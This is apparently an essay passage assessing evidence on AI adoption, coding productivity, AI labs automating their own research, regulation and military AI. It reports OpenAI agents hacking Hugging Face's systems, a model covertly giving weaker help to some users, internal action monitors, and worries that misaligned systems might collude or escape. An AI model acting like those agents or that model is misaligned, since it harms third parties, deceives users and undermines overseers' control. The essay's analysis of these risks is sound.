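Some of this use is unnecessary. In IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 41% of developers surveyed by the software company Atlassian admitted that they sometimes use AI more than they need to because they feel their employer expects it. Employers may be encouraging this by tracking use. In ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), 51% of technical managers said their organisation tracked how many tokens its programmers used, while only 28% said it tracked the time AI saved.

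Code repositories provide evidence of AI use that doesn't rely on surveys, but the results vary widely with the method. Researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million Python contributions. They estimated that AI helped write about a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked only for explicit traces of AI and found them in 17% of pull requests to public AI projects at 224 organisations, up from none in early 2024. The real share must be higher, since programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

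### Does AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI makes software developers faster. Fortune (2025) reports that it recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on projects they were already working on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

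METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but its trial can't measure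 by how much.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own gains from AI, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

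### A company that set out to double its output

Most studies observe programmers for a few weeks or months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He chose to measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning those that colleagues had accepted into the main code.

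By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, merged or not, which was 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced nothing that month, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by 46%, by comparing developers with their own earlier output and adjusting for monthly changes that affected everyone. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found little sign that people were gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in length.

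The company had almost ideal conditions for adoption, with unlimited spending on AI tools and strong support from management, but it still took ten months to reach its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after roughly nine months. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. These results fit Narayanan's view that learning curves slow adoption, though the learning here took months, not the decades he expects for the later reorganisation of work.

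Human review also failed to keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewers checked rose from 19% to 84%.

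So far, this doesn't seem to have caused a collapse in quality, since developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. But that measure wouldn't detect code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

Reviews have become rarer elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. But among "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI got no explicit review before people closed them, and that those from people who didn't own the project got less scrutiny than those from its core members.

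### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces what happens to all this code. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to keep people who had quietly adopted AI out of the control group. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that carry out assignments alone.

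| What developers produce | Amount after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A release is a numbered version of a program that people can install, so releases are the closest of these measures to a count of finished products.

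Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because later stages still depend on people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, suppose that output *Y* depends equally on code *X* and human effort *H*, and that all three start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

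*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. But if better tools also let people review and integrate twice as much, ten times as much code raises output to about 2.5 times its original level. How much further AI can speed up software therefore depends largely on whether it can also take over the later stages.

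Some evidence suggests that AI coding tools are beginning to increase how much software gets released. Autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%, and newer tools have raised them by more. Counting releases may understate the gains, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

Demand could be another limit. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but has changed little on SourceForge, a fourth marketplace. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four, and more of the apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the apps weren't very good or people need time to find and adopt them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

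### Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had often caused small memory leaks and occasionally crashes. Another language, Rust, would catch a large share of these mistakes automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting it would take three engineers about a year, with no time for other work, so he had never seriously considered it.

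Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had AI do the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026. He first spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. After that, as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning. At Anthropic's normal prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

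Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the agents finished translating in about two days, but none of the code ran. They then fixed some 1,600 errors in about 12 hours and spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass. Sumner watched for recurring problems, such as the agents undoing one another's work early on, and changed the instructions when he found them.

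This was possible because Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one. Sumner later found and fixed 19 new bugs that the tests had missed, mostly in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

Sumner has worked for Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company hadn't yet released, so he has a stake in the story. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed that Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, was running on the Rust version by July. Anthropic had put the code into production on a very large number of machines while other users of Bun could still get it only as a test build.

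The port is good evidence that AI can do a year's worth of this kind of programming in under two weeks. It is weaker evidence about software in general, because the old program already specified what the new one should do, and few projects have such thorough tests. Sumner also didn't have to persuade a customer that the work was worth doing.

### Has the bottleneck gone, or moved?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect faster coding to move the bottleneck and change what programmers do. Much of the survey evidence fits that view. In JetBrains's annual report, as covered in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, but 58% said they spent more time reviewing what AI had produced. Entrepreneur reports that one engineer told Business Insider he now spends more time asking agents to do the work he used to enjoy. Willison, who works for himself, finds his job more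 fulfilling because he can finish projects that once needed a small team.

Coding may never have been the main obstacle. In Atlassian's survey, developers complained most about finding information and sitting in meetings, and coding hasn't been among the top obstacles in three years. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though nearly all their organisations had adopted it. Developers might now underestimate the savings, since after a year of using AI they may no longer remember how long things took without it. But half of them also spend at least four hours a week managing AI tools. Atlassian's technology chief concluded that the bottleneck had shifted to managing AI's work.

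The forecasters can accept all this and still regard software as the exception that matters most. AI companies need a great deal of software to build better models, and the later limits affect them less than most companies. They don't need to find customers for programs their own researchers are waiting to use. They can also decide for themselves how much review those programs need, as Anthropic did with Bun. If AI reviewers are good enough, the human effort in Demirer and colleagues' model will stop being scarce sooner in an AI company than almost anywhere else. The forecasters must separately assume that better software would then speed up research, since researchers also need computing power and good ideas.

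The forecasters were clearly right about the adoption of AI in software. Programmers took it up in large numbers, and many now use it for much of the day. AI developers therefore have plenty of users to learn from, so slow adoption is a poor reason to expect AI to improve slowly at programming. The evidence on productivity, however, is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, at least for programs that have to reach customers.

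### Is other digital work like programming?

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) found AI improving rapidly across a wide range of work. They collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers on over 3,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. AI was getting better at most of these tasks gradually, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that software differs from other digital work largely in how people check and use the work, rather than in how good models are at it.

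| Work | How a mistake usually comes to light | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A test fails, often within minutes | The programmer, who loses time |
| Customer support | The customer complains | The customer and the company |
| Translation | Somebody who reads both languages notices | The reader, who may never know |
| Marketing | Few people respond | The advertiser |
| Online fraud | The victim doesn't pay | Almost nobody |

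People can do all of this work on a computer, generally without a licence. A marketing team can try ten versions of an advertisement and keep the one that sells best, which is almost as convenient as running a software test. Translation is harder to check, because a client who can't read the original won't notice a fluent mistake. The client may not mind a mistake in a hotel brochure but will probably still pay a person to check a contract. A company can quite safely let AI answer customers' questions, but it has more reason to be careful once the AI can give refunds.

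Where AI can make a finished product by itself, supply has grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Another study found that a very large number of new pictures appeared on a stock image marketplace, at the expense of established sellers. Both cases resemble the app stores, where people could publish far more apps but demand for them did not grow. Software therefore looks fairly typical of lightly regulated digital work in how easily people can start using AI and how much it lets them produce. It is less typical in having automatic tests, which let people hand large pieces of work to AI without reading every line.

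Online fraud may be the easiest use of AI to adopt. A company that sends ten thousand customers a badly written message loses their trust, but a fraudster can ignore everyone who doesn't reply. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply here, because an attacker can do harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They add that they had never relied on slow diffusion to contain misuse. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

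This concession matters because the defenders are often slow adopters. A fraudster can use a new model the day it comes out, while the bank he targets may need months to approve a tool to detect the fraud. Slow adoption could therefore make AI more harmful at first, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in stronger defences throughout society. They also think testing models before release could help, if it gave defenders more time to prepare.

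## Do regulation and caution slow AI inside the companies that build it?

An AI company can start using a new model as soon as training produces something useful. The first users are its own engineers, so it doesn't have to persuade customers, go through a procurement office, or get the kind of approval that regulators require for medical devices. This internal use can begin months before a release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff were using several unreleased models in autumn 2026. The company had finished training one of them in July.

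In 2025, the AI Futures Project based much of its case on this freedom, arguing that AI laboratories are "not heavily regulated" and that "no particular obstacle" keeps them from using their latest models quickly. It also assumes that progress compounds because each better model speeds up work on the next. Heavy use alone wouldn't guarantee this, since the remaining research problems could get harder as fast as the models improve.

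### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their work AI now does.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI: agents' working time for each hour of human work | Under 1 hour before June 2026 | 3.1 hours in mid-August 2026 |

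Each company chose what to measure and did the counting itself. The first row comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

For the second row, Anthropic rated its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at these two levels and none at full autonomy. It based the ratings on Slack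 messages and other internal documents, so they depend partly on what staff wrote down.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean that researchers can give the system clearly specified tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days, though it may not complete them reliably. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person only four to eight hours.

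We can't use these measures to determine which company has automated more. For example, a company could use agents for many hours without letting them lead anything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common list of research tasks to make such figures easier to compare. OpenAI already uses Epoch's list to sort what its agents do, and Anthropic uses Epoch's scale to rate how independently Claude works. For a proper comparison, both companies would have to publish both measures.

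### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives every new model the same piece of code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The goal is fixed and a program can check the result, so models can practise this sort of task without users.

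A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic asked them to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

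Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

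Anthropic and OpenAI both say people still set the direction. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what agents write, even though researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August.

### Twelve times the output, twice the pace

Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks examining its research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether using AI internally speeds up progress. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80%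 of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would only be a return to normal.

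Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls, where those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how both figures could still be roughly right. If a share *p* of the original working time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

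1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times as fast. Suppose that AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole process then goes 1.85 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. Even if that half took no time at all, the process would go only twice as fast. But if AI sped up 90% of the work by the same factor of 12, the whole process would go 5.7 times as fast. Future progress would therefore depend much more on extending AI to the remaining work than on making it faster at what it already does.

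Limited human attention is one of the remaining constraints. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a later Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, feedback or approval. Without those waits, agents could in principle do five times as much work per session, though a person would have stopped some of that work. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

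This is a real limit inside a laboratory and resembles the slow learning that Narayanan expects elsewhere, but it operates over months. Anthropic has also handed part of the review to an AI reviewer, which now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. METR saw no evidence of shortages of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

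### Do people in the laboratories trust AI enough?

Narayanan had said he would substantially change his views if Cotra's scenario came true and staff deferred to AI across broad areas, even letting it lead teams and move large sums of money.

AI use at Anthropic is now broad enough to fit the first part of her description. With AI, the company's lawyers process more contracts, its accounts department processes more invoices and its salespeople close more deals. A system that "leads" a task also has some of a team leader's responsibilities. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

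The evidence doesn't show companies deferring to AI, so it falls short of what Narayanan described. A person supervises even the tasks that Claude leads, and agents spend most of a session waiting for people. AI can also process more invoices without deciding whom to pay. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If it kept rising at a similar speed, Narayanan's test could be met within a year or two, at least for research.

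Cotra thought outsiders probably wouldn't get this kind of access to company records, but they now have some of it. Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has promised regular reports on unauthorised or unexpected behaviour by its models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

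Narayanan supported such transparency because it would make sudden change less likely, and he considered it a much lighter measure than restricting openly available models. In a joint statement in Asterisk, he and the forecasters also warned that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic. But outsiders still have to take METR's judgement partly on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

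### When OpenAI paused training

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was running in its own research environment had hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express describes several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents that year.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards. When OpenAI described the episode in early September, some work had resumed under stronger controls and some was still on hold.

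OpenAI added a second set of restrictions on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. Staff could now run the model only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

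If a 17.2% rise in the computing power used by other models replaced 85% of a 59.2% fall for Astra-class models, the other models must have been using about 2.9 times as much to begin with (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in question, and the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction held back one family of models, but the company used most of the freed computing power for others. OpenAI concludes that computing power will move to other uses when new controls restrict one of them, and that discussions about slowing AI should take this into account.

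Staff also used agents more than ever during these weeks. Willison (2026) highlights an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model could account for part of the increase, so the amount of work may have risen less than the spending. Still, the chart shows little sign that caution reduced internal use.

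OpenAI describes the July pause as fulfilling its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. The pause was a real limit, which the AI Futures Project's "no particular obstacle" doesn't account for. But OpenAI imposed it on itself, after the damage had happened, and could decide when to lift it. The pause also lasted only two weeks, far less than the years that safety added to the development of self-driving cars.

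Not all of the company's leaders think this is enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. Anthropic argues that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. It wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check that the others had done so.

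Caution can also apply to customers without applying to staff. In June, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would, without telling them, give less effective help to people trying to build frontier language models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's staff could still use its best model for that kind of research. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that a company that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement should give everyone else its best model and not use it for frontier research itself. Anthropic backed down after widespread complaints from researchers, according to Willison.

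### What the law covers

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of strict regulation, referring to its requirements for "high-risk AI", which cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices. These rules can delay a hospital's use of AI, but they do little to stop an AI company from using its own model to write training code. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a set threshold of training compute, which can be before the model goes on the market.

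California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Other duties begin only at release, when a developer must publish a report on the new model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

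These laws mainly require companies to plan for risks and disclose them. None of the three requires government permission before a company's engineers start using a new model. The laws might still slow a company down a little, because writing a safety plan takes time and the company may face penalties for ignoring a plan it has published. But they probably slow research much less than OpenAI's own restrictions do.

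Stricter federal rules seemed unlikely in September 2026. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely. So the AI Futures Project's description of the laboratories was still largely accurate on regulation.

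### Can a model do harm before its release?

Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits and risks "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this claim, because agents in a research environment harmed another company without any customer adopting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had already deployed the agents in the sense that matters for safety, because it had given them tools and set them to work. Those decisions created the risk, and better isolation, narrower permissions and closer monitoring could all reduce it without halting model development. They also wrote "primarily", which allows for exceptions.

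Narayanan had said in his conversation with Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He would rather let defences improve gradually against weaker models than first face the problem with a very strong one. On this view, the Hugging Face incident is a useful warning, and OpenAI's response is an example of the adjustment he expects. The joint statement similarly recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not behave as its developers intended, and building controls that would work even if it is misaligned.

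This defends their safety advice well, but it makes slow diffusion less reassuring. If internal use counts as deployment, a company can deploy a powerful model long before hospitals or banks adopt it. The wider economy may still change slowly, as Narayanan predicts, but slow adoption no longer guarantees a delay between a capability arriving and the first serious harm, even when nobody intends harm.

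How much this matters depends on whether companies' internal controls work. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action before its internal agents carry it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of them.

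People can review only a tiny fraction of that much activity themselves. Cotra doubts that they can always rely on AI systems to keep one another in check, because misaligned systems might cooperate against human control. Narayanan expects that defenders can keep up by using better AI, provided they start while the failures are still small.

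## Does military and great-power rivalry override institutional limits?

In the forecasters' argument, armed forces are among the adopters that matter most, along with laboratories and governments. An army facing a dangerous enemy has a strong reason to use a new technology before anyone has shown that it's safe. Rivalry could lead armed forces to adopt AI faster than civilian organisations do, or lead governments to loosen the rules on developers or fund better models. Faster military adoption would mostly affect how widely people use AI, unless developers learn things from military use that they can't learn elsewhere. Looser rules and public funding could raise capability itself.

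Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, quotes this passage in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) and argues that the pressures that usually slow adoption are weak in war. The risk of a lawsuit may deter a doctor from using an unproven tool, but a commander who waits may lose to an enemy who didn't. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, civilians on the battlefield suffer from many of the mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from discovering the faults.

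Outside the military, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about arms races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications, in which careless companies can undercut careful ones. They point out that regulators have dealt with such races before, in industries from steamboats to aviation. But in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish found the race with China "somewhat absent" from their essay, although it is prominent in *AI 2027*.

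### From 80,000 users to two million

The Pentagon was slow to adopt generative AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a task force studied the technology for almost 18 months before approving further investment, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

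The Pentagon's AI contracts with four companies are worth at most $800 million in total. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explains that the companies compete for individual orders, and that the Pentagon doesn't have to take up all its options. The AI Futures Project cited the $800 million as evidence that the military planned to use AI for something, and noted that such contracts didn't arrive until late 2026 in its scenario. The contracts showed that the Pentagon intended to adopt AI, but not how much it would use.

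Use then grew quickly. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The platform first offered Google's Gemini. In September, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for its three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month, a senior official said that more than two million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

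That is about two thirds of the workforce. In the spring 2026 national survey by Bick and colleagues, only 39% of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon's count comes from one of its own officials and could include people who asked a single question. But the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that a huge bureaucracy needs many years to get most of its staff to try AI.

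Most of the uses officials describe are office work. They have used the platform to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The Army also has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. These are officials' own accounts of their successes, so they don't show how much the average user gains.

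An army can also order people to adopt AI. In its strategy, the Pentagon threatens to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of it. Sullivan says this has no equivalent in the private sector, where firms decide for themselves. But a firm can give its own staff similar orders, as at the software company whose technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output. Rivalry gives the Pentagon a reason to issue such orders but may not be what makes them effective.

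### What speed runs into

The strategy is a six-page memo from January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department calls for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would now treat obstacles such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This was the Pentagon's third strategy for accelerating AI in four years (Defense One, 2026).

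The 30-day target conflicts with how the armed forces approve software. Before a program can run on a military network, officials have to certify that it is secure, which routinely takes three to six months or longer (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. If each approval takes six months, the newest model soldiers can use will be six to nine months old. With 30-day approvals, it would be one to four months old. Slow approval leaves soldiers with much older models, but the company can keep developing its next one during the wait.

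Approval for one part of the military often doesn't count in another. The Army may clear a model for its office network and then have to assess it again for use in the field. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy doesn't have to look at the test results before it considers the program for ships' turbines. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence. Courtney, a naval engineering officer, thinks the Barrier Removal Board will help with individual cases but won't create a permanent process for one service to accept another's approval.

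Congress has added duties that the board can't waive. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance, and required it to set up a team to assess models. Courtney thinks neither the act nor the memo gives the people who buy and test these systems guidance on how to meet both sets of demands at once.

Poor data slow adoption too. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions, is still trying to create a single authoritative source for its data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. The agency hopes AI will predict shortages earlier. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver. An accurate forecast could save a lot of time, but the agency would still have to wait for the part.

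The Pentagon's oversight of AI has meanwhile struggled to keep up. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to share advice had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

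Military adoption can stay slow even when rivalry reduces caution. The Pentagon has weakened some of its checks, but approvals remain slow, partly because the services lack shared standards and enough people to develop them. A common test that all the services trusted could make adoption both faster and safer.

### War as a testing ground

Chatbots that draft reports are very different from weapons that choose targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. In 2025, Breaking Defense wrote that the military severely restricts, but does not completely prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

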